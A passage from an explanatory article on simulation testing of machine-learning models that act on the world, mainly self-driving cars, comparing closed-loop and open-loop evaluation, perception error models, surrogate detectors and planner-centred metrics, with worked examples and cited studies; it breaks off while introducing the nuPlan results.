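# Simulation testing of machine-learning models that act on the world

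## What a simulation test is and when a model needs one

A simulation test runs a machine-learning model inside a modelled world and measures what happens to the whole system around it, such as whether a car crashes, a robot arm drops a cup, or users of a video service stop coming back. It suits models whose outputs turn into actions. Self-driving cars are the best-known case, and regulators have begun to require simulation tests for them. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to prove their systems through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and to show that their virtual tools are credible (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*,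 2026).

Most machine-learning models are never tested in simulation. Their developers set aside some examples with known answers, the test set, and count how often the model gets them right. Josh Tobin's *Testing & Explainability*, a lecture in the 2021 course Full Stack Deep Learning, explains that if the test data and the live data come from the same distribution, the model's *expected* performance on *that metric* will be the same in both. But live data can drift away from the test data, and an average over the whole test set reveals little about rare cases. The model is also only one component of a larger system, whose other components can break, and the metric is usually a stand-in for what people care about. Tobin quotes a former engineer at a self-driving company who thought that even if the industry had a car that worked, no one would know, because no one was confident of how to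 evaluate it.

Models that act are also harder to test because their outputs change their later inputs. If a driving model steers slightly too far left, the next camera frame is taken from a position that the human drivers in the training data rarely occupied, so the model is more likely to make another error. A recorded test set doesn't capture this effect because the recording follows the human's path whatever the model outputs.

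Some mistakes are also more serious than others. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the examples of a door camera that never works for people under five feet tall and a spam filter that deletes alerts from banks. Either could still have a good average score.

According to Tobin, the purpose of a simulation test is to "understand how the model performance could affect the rest of the system". He says these tests are useful for autonomous vehicles, robotics and recommendation systems, but hard to build well because they require a working model of the world and a varied set of scenarios to run in it.

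(The phrase has a second, narrower use. In the CMU slides, "simulation-based testing" means rendering a scene, adding noise, running a vision model on the picture and comparing its answer with what the simulator put there. That is a neat way to get labelled images for nothing. But the model's answer has no effect on the next picture, so the exercise is closer to a synthetic test set.)

### One rollout, step by step

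The *system under test* is the model together with the software and controls that turn its outputs into actions. Its *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that maps what the system has observed to what it does. A *scenario* is a starting situation, with the conditions and actors that shape how it unfolds, and one run of the system through one scenario is a *rollout*. The steps are the same for very different machines:

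| Step | Self-driving car | Robot arm | Video recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Car at 50 km/h, pedestrian at the kerb 35 m ahead | Cup on a cluttered table, empty rack beside it | User with a viewing history opens the app |
| Observation | Camera images, own speed | Camera images, joint angles | Recent views, time of day, available videos |
| Model output | Planned path for the next few seconds | Target motion for the gripper | A score for each candidate video |
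| Action | Steering and braking, after the controller | Motor commands, after force limits | A page of videos, after content filters |
| World update | Car moves; pedestrian walks on or stops | Cup lifts, slides or tips | User watches, skips or leaves |
| Next observation | Images from the car's new position | Images of the cup in its new place | A history that includes what the user just watched |
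| Outcome | Collision or safe passage | Cup in the rack, or on the floor | User returns next week, or doesn't |

The steps from the model output to the next observation repeat until the scenario ends. The test reports only the outcome, though engineers will want the rest of the log when something goes wrong.

At 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 metres a second, and if it brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop. The pedestrian steps into the lane 35 metres ahead and stays there. The simulator updates the world ten times a second, which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) gives as the usual minimum. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 20 frames out of 1,000, so both score 98% on the test set. The first detector's misses are isolated, so at worst it loses one frame when the pedestrian appears. The car travels an extra 1.4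 metres and stops with nearly 20 metres to spare. The second detector's misses all come in a row, because it can't pick out a dark coat against a hedge. It loses two seconds, so the car travels 28 metres before it brakes, has 7 metres left, and hits the pedestrian at roughly 36 km/h.

The same loop has a compact notation, which follows (slightly simplified) Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*. Write $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action, and $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$ for the history so far. The policy $\pi$ picks the action and the modelled world $\widehat{\mathcal{E}}$ supplies the next observation:

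$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim \widehat{\mathcal{E}}(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t).$$

A complete rollout is a trajectory $\tau$. If $Y(\tau)$ is the outcome, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, then $N$ rollouts give the estimate

$$\widehat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y(\tau_i).$$

This estimates the collision rate on real roads only if the scenarios appear in the sample as often as they do in traffic and $\widehat{\mathcal{E}}$ responds as the real world would, and both conditions take work to meet.

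### Open loop and closed loop

*Open-loop evaluation* scores a model on recorded data that its actions cannot change, while in *closed-loop simulation* the model's actions change what it observes next. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), an open-loop test scores a policy in situations an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations the policy got itself into. Practitioners in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) complained that open-loop tests lack feedback, so a perception error never reaches the modules downstream and engineers can't measure how much harm it would have done.

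A test can use a simulator and still be open-loop. In NAVSIM v1, a widely used driving benchmark, the policy produces one plan from a recorded scene. A simple simulation then rolls that plan forward for a few seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark checks the result for collisions, but the policy receives no new observations during the simulation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes it as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics, which seems right.

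There are halfway cases as well. *DriveE2E* (2025), another driving benchmark, generates fresh sensor images as the tested car moves, so the car does see the consequences of its own steering. The other road users follow *log replay*, meaning that they repeat their recorded movements and will not brake for anyone. So a reader who meets the words "closed loop" in a paper should check two things: where the observations come from, and whether anybody else in the scene reacts. (A further trap is that Yu and colleagues apply the same pair of words to tests of the simulator. For them, an open-loop test has the simulator predict from a real history, and a closed-loop test has it continue from its own predictions.)

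Closed-loop runs take more computing, since each step has to wait for the one before, and that creates a standing temptation to use a cheaper score as a substitute. Whether the substitute is any good depends on how well two sets of scores agree across many systems. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely they follow a straight line. For systems with scores $x_i$ on one test and $y_i$ on the other,

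$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}},$$

which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. *Rank correlation*, or Spearman correlation, applies the same formula to the systems' places in the order. If three robots succeed 50, 60 and 70% of the time in simulation and 10, 11 and 40% of the time in the laboratory, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.88. Both figures look splendid, and yet the simulator has overstated every robot's success by at least 30 points. Correlation is useful for choosing between systems and much less so for predicting how often one of them will fail.

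Cao and colleagues scored 83 driving planners in a closed-loop simulator and on a test that needs less computation and uses images rendered in advance. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.89. Average displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, showed almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores.

### Two senses of "world model"

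Whatever computes the world-update step is usually called a *world model*. In the broad sense, the term covers anything that computes how the world responds to the system's actions, such as hand-written equations for tyres and brakes, a rule for how the driver behind reacts, or a neural network. *Business World Model* (2026) traces the idea back to control theory and the hand-crafted symbolic models of early planning programs, with learned versions appearing by the late twentieth century. In the narrow sense, the term means only a neural network trained to predict the next observation from past observations and actions, which is more clearly called a *learned world model*.

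*World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition of a world model. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robot manipulation, finds that some groups treat video generation as central, while others insist on prediction that depends on actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) proposes keeping the term for systems that maintain an internal state, model how it changes and make testable predictions. Under that proposal, a hand-written physics engine could qualify, but a system that only generates video might not.

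For testing, whether a simulator's predictions depend on actions matters far more than whether the simulator is a neural network. Yu and colleagues distinguish the distribution of likely futures given the history, $P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t)$, from the distribution of futures if someone *sets* the next actions from outside, $P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t, do(a_{t:t+H-1}))$. A simulation test needs the second. A network trained on street video from careful human drivers, who nearly always brake when a pedestrian steps out, may well show the car slowing down in such a scene even when the policy under test has commanded full throttle. The video would look convincing, and the test would hide the policy's failure to brake.

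### How simulation compares with other tests

A team can test what its model will do in several ways besides simulation. In *shadow running*, the new model receives live inputs while something else, such as the old model or a human driver, stays in control. In an *A/B test*, the team gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results.

| Test | Cost | Danger | Repeatability | Realism |
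|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | Low | None | Exact | Real data, but no consequences |
| Shadow running | Moderate; needs the live system | Very low | Poor | Real inputs, but no consequences |
| Simulation | High to build, lower per run | None | High | Only as good as the world model |
| Track or laboratory trial | High per run | Some, in a controlled place | Middling | Real machine, staged surroundings |
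| A/B test | Low once the service is running | Falls on users | Statistical | Real users and real effects |
| Supervised road driving | High | Real, with a human ready to take over | Poor | Real traffic |

Shadow running is probably the most efficient method in the table for catching software faults. Tobin recommends it for finding discrepancies between the model on a developer's laptop and the one in production. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research vehicle with a "ghost mode", in which the driving software runs on live sensor data while disconnected from the actuators. But shadow running leaves the loop open, because the software's decisions don't affect what the sensors record next. If the software would have pulled out and the human driver waited, the next image comes from a car that waited. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) concludes that a reliable safety assessment has to close the loop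 somehow.

Supervised driving does close it. In the autonomous mode of the *EDGAR* car, a safety driver can override the steering, brake and accelerator, and the software caps speed, acceleration and steering rate. But serious failures are so rare that counting them requires enormous mileage. Testers also cannot repeat the same near miss on demand.

Test tracks only partly fix that. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes them as safer and more reproducible than field tests, but notes the setup costs and the difficulty of choreographing every actor precisely. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian ranged from 3 to 14 metres across repeated track runs of a single test case. Miniature vehicles are cheaper, and *Simulation to Reality* (2025) places them between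 pure simulation and full-size cars.

A simulator can restore the same starting state any number of times, and it can stage a child running into the road without endangering anyone. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that real-world tests are more realistic than simulation but worse on cost, agility, scalability and controllability, with mixed-reality tests in between. However, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls closed-loop benchmarks expensive and high-variance, and building the simulator takes additional labour. The larger worry is the *reality gap*, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation.

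In practice, engineers use the results of one method to guide another. DGITM's *The use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a guide from the French government's transport directorate, states that no single method is enough to validate an automated transport system. It suggests using simulation to find difficult scenarios, which engineers then reproduce in physical tests. In the 2020 track study, researchers did this with two test cases that had failed in simulation, running them eight times in total with a real car. Five of the eight runs broke the safety requirement, and one of those five involved a collision.

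### When a simulation test is not worth building

Some models have outputs that barely affect their later inputs. A model that reads chest X-rays gets the next patient's scan whatever it concluded about the last one. Its mistakes can be very serious, but the remedy is a better test set, with separate scores for the patient groups and errors that matter most. A simulator would add little and might create false confidence. The CMU slides give cancer prognosis as an example of a poor fit even for the narrower kind of simulation they describe, because nobody knows the relationship between inputs and outputs well enough to generate the cases.

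The boundary is not always obvious. A spam filter resembles the X-ray reader, but its decisions affect the messages it sees later, because spammers notice what gets through and adapt. This feedback loop is slow and runs through people whose behaviour is hard to model, so watching the live filter closely is probably a better use of money than simulating spammers.

Simulation is also unnecessary where a live trial is easy and harmless. If a video service wants to know whether larger thumbnails get more clicks, it can show them to 1% of users. Tobin describes this kind of small release as a common way to A/B test a model. Real users give better evidence than simulated ones. The case for a live trial is weaker when the harm is slow or hard to undo. A recommender that narrows what people watch may do very well for two weeks but lose users over a year, and they will have left by the time the A/B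 test shows the problem.

Whether a robot arm needs a simulation test depends on its task. An arm that sorts foam blocks in a cage can run on the real blocks all day, and the worst result is a dropped block. A simulator starts to be worth using when the same arm handles glassware or works next to a person, or when there are fifty candidate policies to compare within a week.

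## Choose the outcome to measure and trace how model errors reach it

Once a team has decided to build a simulation test, it has to choose the number that the test will estimate. Usually this is an expected outcome over the situations the system will meet in use, with common situations counting for more than rare ones:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s} w(s)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y(\tau)\mid s,\pi\big].$$

Here $s$ is a scenario and $w(s)$ is its *exposure*, meaning how often it occurs in real operation. As before, $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is one rollout and $Y(\tau)$ is the outcome of that rollout. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over whatever varies when the same scenario runs again, such as sensor noise or the moment when a pedestrian looks up. A simulation test replaces that expectation with an average over $n_s$ rollouts of each scenario:

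$$\widehat{J}(\pi)=\sum_{s} w(s)\,\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}Y(\tau_{s,i}).$$

If the weights are shares that add up to 1, the result is an average per scenario. If they are rates, such as occurrences per 10,000 km, the result is a rate too. (Finding good weights is part of assembling the scenarios.)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 10,000 km, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2% of rollouts. Other vehicles cut in 100 times over the same distance, and the car hits them in 0.1% of rollouts. Pedestrians then account for 0.02 collisions per 10,000 km and cut-ins for 0.1, which is five times as many, even though each cut-in is far less likely to end in a collision. An unweighted average of the two collision rates would miss this because it ignores how often each scenario occurs.

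### Outcomes and their stand-ins

The choice of $Y$ can reverse that conclusion. If $Y$ is 1 for any collision, the cut-ins matter more. If $Y$ measures expected injury, one pedestrian hit at 40 km/h may outweigh many scraped bumpers. For a robot arm, the natural outcome is whether it finishes the task, and for a recommender, it is whether the user returns.

The rules for ending a rollout also help define the outcome. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) runs a closed-loop driving test on 913 scenes, with one rollout each, and stops scoring at events such as the first collision or departure from the road. A car that crashes and would have crashed again later therefore gets the same collision count as a car that would have crashed only once.

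A test that measures safety also needs to measure progress, because otherwise a car that never moves would get a perfect score. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a road where the other traffic had right of way. A run could end with a safe crossing, a collision or the car waiting forever.

Collisions are rare and retention is slow to show, so teams often measure something more convenient. In driving, they usually measure the smallest distance between the car and anyone else, which is useful even for runs without a crash. But this distance doesn't always change with the collision rate. When Nascimento and colleagues gave the car wrong distances to the crossing vehicles, the smallest gap shrank significantly. The estimated odds of a collision rose by 46%, but the 95% interval ran from 32% lower to 174% higher.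 We can't tell from that experiment whether the gap is the more sensitive measure or the car passed closer without getting into more danger.

Stand-in measures for other systems have similar problems. A robot policy can grip the cup on every attempt and then smash it against the rack, so the grasp rate is a poor guide to task success. A recommender can increase clicks with misleading thumbnails but drive away the users who clicked. The risk is greatest when a team trains or tunes the system on the stand-in, because training can then raise the score without improving the real outcome.

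### Two detectors with the same score

Model accuracy is also a stand-in. Equally accurate models can pose very different risks, as with the two pedestrian detectors earlier. For example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its sensors could first pick out an obstacle at 40 metres. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs $15^2/(2\times 6)=18.75$ metres to stop. That leaves 21.25 metres, which it covers in 1.4 seconds. If the detector finds the obstacle within that time, the car stops before reaching it.

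Two detectors run at ten frames a second, and both find 95% of objects in each frame. Each has 14 frames in which to find the obstacle. The first detector's misses are independent from frame to frame, so the probability that it misses the obstacle in all 14 is $0.05^{14}$, or about $6\times10^{-19}$. The second misses the same 5% of objects in every frame, so the car hits any of those objects in its path at full speed.

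Most real detectors probably fall between these extremes. Let $a$ be the probability that a missed object is detected in the next frame, and $b$ the probability that a detected object is missed in the next frame. The long-run detection rate is $a/(a+b)$ and the average run of misses lasts $1/a$ frames, so many pairs of $a$ and $b$ give the same 95% detection rate but different average runs of misses. The probability of missing the object in all 14 frames is $0.05\,(1-a)^{13}$.

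| Detector, 95% per frame | $a$ | Average miss | Encounters ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.95 | 0.1 s | 6 in 10¹⁹ |
| Persistent misses | 0.05 | 2 s | 2.6% |
| Permanent misses | 0 | Whole encounter | 5% |

The software that processes the detector's output also affects the outcome. Suppose the tracker, which links detections from frame to frame, suppresses false alarms by passing on an object only after four detections in a row. Brief misses then become dangerous because each one restarts the count. The detector with independent misses now fails to get the obstacle through in about 1 encounter in 1,260. That is still 63 times better than the detector with permanent misses, but far worse than the $6\times10^{-19}$ without this rule.

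Late detections also differ in severity. If the detector finds the obstacle after 1.9 seconds instead of 1.4, the car has 11.5 metres left and hits it at about 34 km/h, with less than 40% of the original kinetic energy. In a plain collision count, this crash weighs the same as one at 54 km/h.

### How errors compound

In the detector example, the errors only delayed the braking. Steering errors can also lead to further errors, as with the car that drifts left of the human driver's path. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get for a policy trained to copy an expert.

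Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert visits, the copy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ with average probability $\varepsilon$. If $C$ is the expected total cost, then

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

The copy follows the expert until its first error, so the measured error rate applies up to that point. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the error rate at step $t$, the probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, and these rates add up to $T\varepsilon$. There is no guarantee after that error, so the proof assumes the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step. There are at most $T$ such steps, which gives a bound of $T\times T\varepsilon$.

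Ten decisions a second for ten seconds gives $T=100$. If $\varepsilon=0.001$, a model whose outputs didn't affect its later inputs would make 0.1 errors on average. For a policy whose actions do affect its later inputs, the bound on the extra cost is 10, out of a possible 100. Over twenty seconds, that bound rises to 40.

The quadratic bound is an upper limit. Ross and Bagnell showed that loss can grow that fast, but a car that drifts 20 centimetres and steers back adds almost no loss. In a 2011 paper with Geoffrey Gordon, they gave a better bound for tasks where the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most $u$ of extra loss. That bound is $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches. To measure it, a team has to let the policy act and ask what the expert would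 have done, which it can do safely in a simulator.

### Modelling the errors instead of the sensors

Testers can trace a detector's mistakes to a collision without simulating camera images and laser scans for every frame. Such sensor simulation takes a lot of computation, and there are ways to test a single component that take less.

A *perception error model* skips the sensors and adds realistic mistakes to what the simulator already knows. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write it as

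$$\widetilde{W}=\mathrm{PEM}(W)=W+\mathcal{E},$$

where $W$ is the true list of objects around the car, $\mathcal{E}$ is the error and $\widetilde{W}$ is the list that the driving policy receives. They ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each, and compared its detections with the human labels. They then divided the space around the car into sectors and distance rings, with four levels of visibility. For each combination, they fitted a two-state chain like the one above for whether Apollo detected an object, and a normal distribution for the error in its position. (The labels come only twice a second, so the data hold little information about shorter misses.)

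The team built one error model for a camera, another for lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) and another for the two combined. They ran each model 500 times in each of three scenarios. When a pedestrian walked out in front of the car, the camera setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but it could not drive safely because its position errors were so large that the car failed to predict the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem. When the car approached a slower vehicle, the camera setup drove safely in 38.4% of runs. Every setup was safer when the scenario included both the slow vehicle and the pedestrian, because the car slowed down for the vehicle.

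This model's main weakness is that it can only corrupt objects that exist. It never adds a false one, so it can't show a car braking hard for an object that isn't there. It also can't reproduce the effects of rain or darkness unless the recordings include them. When the errors come from real recordings, checking the model properly requires physical tests.

Nascimento and colleagues' framework includes phantom vehicles. They injected six kinds of error into the information passed from perception to control and collected 18,356 valid runs, of which 8,695 had no injected error. Perception was still imperfect in those 8,695 runs, and the odds of a collision were about 1 in 100.

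| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 s | 1.81 |
| Wrong distance | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

These ratios probably understate the effect of an actual error. In half of the conditions, the software decided once, at the start of a run, whether to inject the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Given those settings, roughly four in ten runs in the injected group contained no injected error. The researchers also chose the error frequencies rather than measuring them on a real detector. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which errors this simple controller handles badly at one intersection, but it can't give a collision rate for any actual car.

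Other recent work uses error models for design as well as testing. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides perception errors into random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias, so that engineers can analyse the controller mathematically. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) argues that driving policies should account for perception errors from the start. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a more abstract probabilistic model to calculate the probability of an accident when perception fails in one phase of braking or in all of them.

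*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a method of searching for failures. A language model helps choose the distortions, such as errors in speed or lane position. The simulator is simple and fast, and the paper calls the method a proxy that doesn't replace high-fidelity validation.

### Surrogates that stand in for a detector

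A *surrogate model* is a small, fast model trained to reproduce the behaviour of a slow one. Perception error models are surrogates in a broad sense, but a team can also train a surrogate to reproduce a detector that runs inside the simulator. The team can then test both in the same scenarios and compare the results directly.

Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, tested a surrogate for a lidar detector in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The surrogate receives each object's position, size and similar facts, including how much of it is hidden, and predicts whether the detector would find it and where. In one test, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a parked car. With perfect perception, the test car never used more than 9% of its braking power. It braked at full power with the detector,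 and at the same moment with the surrogate. When random noise was added to the true positions but no objects were missed, braking peaked at only 38%. In this scenario, the missed detections delayed the braking. The surrogate cut computing time per frame from 1.64 to 0.09 seconds.

A larger test on varied routes, with a different detector, gave a more mixed picture:

| | Detector | Surrogate | Perfect perception |
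|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The surrogate closely matched the real detector on collision counts, but the time between collisions was 1.5 times as long and the car completed more of its routes. Sadeghi and colleagues trace the difference in route completion to false alarms. The real detector sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle, which confused the planner, while the surrogate can't report objects that aren't there. The surrogate also uses only the current state of each object, so it may not reproduce misses that persist for reasons outside its inputs. The 23 collisions with perfect perception show that the planner has faults that no improvement to the detector would fix.

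### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

*Planner-centred metrics* avoid running a simulator at all. They measure how much a perception error changes what the planner intends to do. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories. For each of the next few moments, it assigns a probability to every place where the car might be. They run it once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the objects that detector $A$ finds in the sensor data $z$, and add up the differences:

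$$\mathrm{PKL}(A)=\sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*_{\le t})\;\Big\|\;p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(z_{\le t}))\Big).$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position $\Delta$ seconds ahead, $p_\theta$ is the planner's prediction, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the planner gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 when given the true objects and 0.1 when the detector misses a pedestrian, the divergence is about 1.76. If the detector misses a car in a distant car park and the prediction stays the same, the divergence is zero.

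Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score, which combines several measures of accuracy. They showed people scenes where the two metrics ranked the danger of errors differently, and 79% of the 730 responses matched PKL's ranking. But the researchers doubted that every respondent had understood the task. PKL assumes that other road users won't react to the car during the few seconds the plan covers.

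A bigger change of plan is not necessarily a worse one. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give the example of a car that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there. The plan changes a lot and nobody gets hurt. Another car swerves only slightly and hits a real cone. Their alternative measures how far an error weakens the planner's preference for $a^*$, the action that it would choose with perfect perception. If $U_p(a)$ is the value that the planner expects from action $a$ given the true scene, and $U_q(a)$ the value given the perceived scene, the score is

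$$\min_a\Big\{\big[U_q(a^*)-U_q(a)\big]-\big[U_p(a^*)-U_p(a)\big]\Big\}.$$

In Li and Yang's metric, a more negative score means a more harmful error. For a car at 14 m/s with gentle brakes, the metric rates missing an obstacle at 30 metres as worse than missing one at 20 metres, because the car could have stopped just in time at 30 metres but would have crashed at 20 metres anyway. PKL rates missing the nearer obstacle as worse. When the two metrics ranked real perception errors differently, human drivers agreed with Li and Yang's 61% of the time. A drawback is that its scores depend on the planner, so a team can't compare scores from different planners.

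Both studies relied on people's opinions as evidence that the metric tracked danger. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested metrics against driving results instead. They put 16 detectors into the same driving system and ran each on 36 routes in CARLA. The table gives the absolute values of the Pearson correlations. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

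| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the plan's final point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The planner-centred metrics did worse than ordinary accuracy, which seriously weakens the case for using them alone but does not settle the question. Schreier and colleagues measured the distance between the two plans and tested neither PKL nor Li and Yang's metric. They used only one planner, and their 16 detectors were eight designs saved at two stages of training. Even if the 16 points were independent, a correlation of 0.85 would have a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.95, so the order of the metrics is less certain than it appears.

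The high correlations for ordinary accuracy are also consistent with the detector example. The detectors in that example had equal accuracy and differed only in when their misses occurred. In the CARLA study, accuracy varied, and a detector with more training probably improved in several ways at once.

The best metric also depended on the outcome. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the driving score fell. They explain that the weighting favours defensive cars, which complete less of the route. Computing these metrics from the driving logs took about four minutes, whereas driving one detector through all the routes took three days. The metrics are therefore useful for discarding weak detectors before comparing the remaining few in closed-loop runs.

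## Decide whether recorded data are enough

A team can also score a whole driving policy on recorded data. The cheapest way is to compare the path that the policy plans with the path that a human driver took from the same starting point. The usual measure is *displacement error*. If the plan puts the car at $\hat{p}_k$ at moment $k$ and the human was at $p_k$, the average and final displacement errors over $K$ moments are

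$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat{p}_k-p_k\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat{p}_K-p_K\rVert.$$

Suppose a lorry is standing at the edge of the lane, and the human driver squeezes past it with half a metre to spare. Planner A moves into the empty lane on the left. Planner B copies the human but passes 0.6 metres closer to the lorry. Both keep the human's speed, so only the sideways distances count:

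| Distance from the human's path (m) | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | ADE | FDE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | Passes safely |
| Planner B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Hits the lorry |

Planner B's average error is a sixth of planner A's.

Most recorded driving is also too easy to reveal differences between planners. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes involve trivial straight driving. A small network that received the car's own motion but no sensor data reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes, even though it would be dangerous on a real street.

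### Why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree

A recording follows the human's path, so it can't show how a policy's errors compound as it drifts from that path. Displacement error also doesn't measure whether small mistakes cancel out. At 10 m/s, a heading error of 1° that alternates between left and right every tenth of a second keeps the car within 2 centimetres of its line. A constant 1° error to the left gives the same mean squared error but takes the car 1.7 metres off course in ten seconds.

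Planner A had a different problem, because there were several good ways past the lorry and the recording contains only one. The recording also shows only how other road users reacted to what the human driver did. (Click logs have the same gap for recommenders.) *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* gives the example of a car that cuts in narrowly. In the replay, the driver behind carries on as before, but in real traffic that driver might brake or swerve and cause a new conflict.

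A car that replans many times a second acts on only the beginning of each plan. In nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, the controller, which turns the plan into steering and braking, uses only the first two seconds. But nuPlan's open-loop score covers eight seconds, so a planner can gain or lose many points on positions that the car never tries to reach.

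### The early evidence

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured the disagreement in CARLA. They trained 45 networks to predict a steering angle from a camera image, tested each at several stages of training, and left the throttle and brake to an expert program. Each driving test consisted of 25 journeys. For the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of journeys completed was only 0.39, ignoring the sign, in a town and weather they had not seen in training. Dropping the other half probably weakens the correlation, but a team usually has to choose among its better models.

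When the validation data also included images from cameras facing 30° to each side, the correlation rose substantially, to 0.77. Those images resemble what a car's camera records after the car has turned off its path, so they cover some of the situations the expert never got into.

Another error measure, *thresholded relative error*, also helped. It counts the frames where the steering error is large relative to the correct angle, and its correlation with success was 0.64 without the extra cameras. It identified the best driver in 10 of 12 small comparisons between models, against 6 for mean squared error. Still, of two networks with similar prediction error, one completed most of its journeys and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

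The improved measures did worse on harder routes. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of one driving model on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score. For a measure that only checks whether the model steers left, right or straight, the correlation was 0.22. In the 2018 study, that measure had a correlation of 0.65 with the completion rate.

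Aich and colleagues got 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on frames where the model was uncertain. They found those frames by switching off random parts of the network several times and measuring how much its output changed. The result is promising, but the formula's weights were tuned, and plain action error tracked the driving score better on a longer outdoor route with a remote-controlled car.

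### The nuPlan reversal

On nuPlan, planners with better open-loop scores tended to score worse in closed-loop tests. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran several planners on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The open-loop score combines displacement and heading errors. The closed-loop scores reward progress, comfort and safe distances, and heavily penalize causing a collision or leaving the road. All the scores run from 0 to 100.

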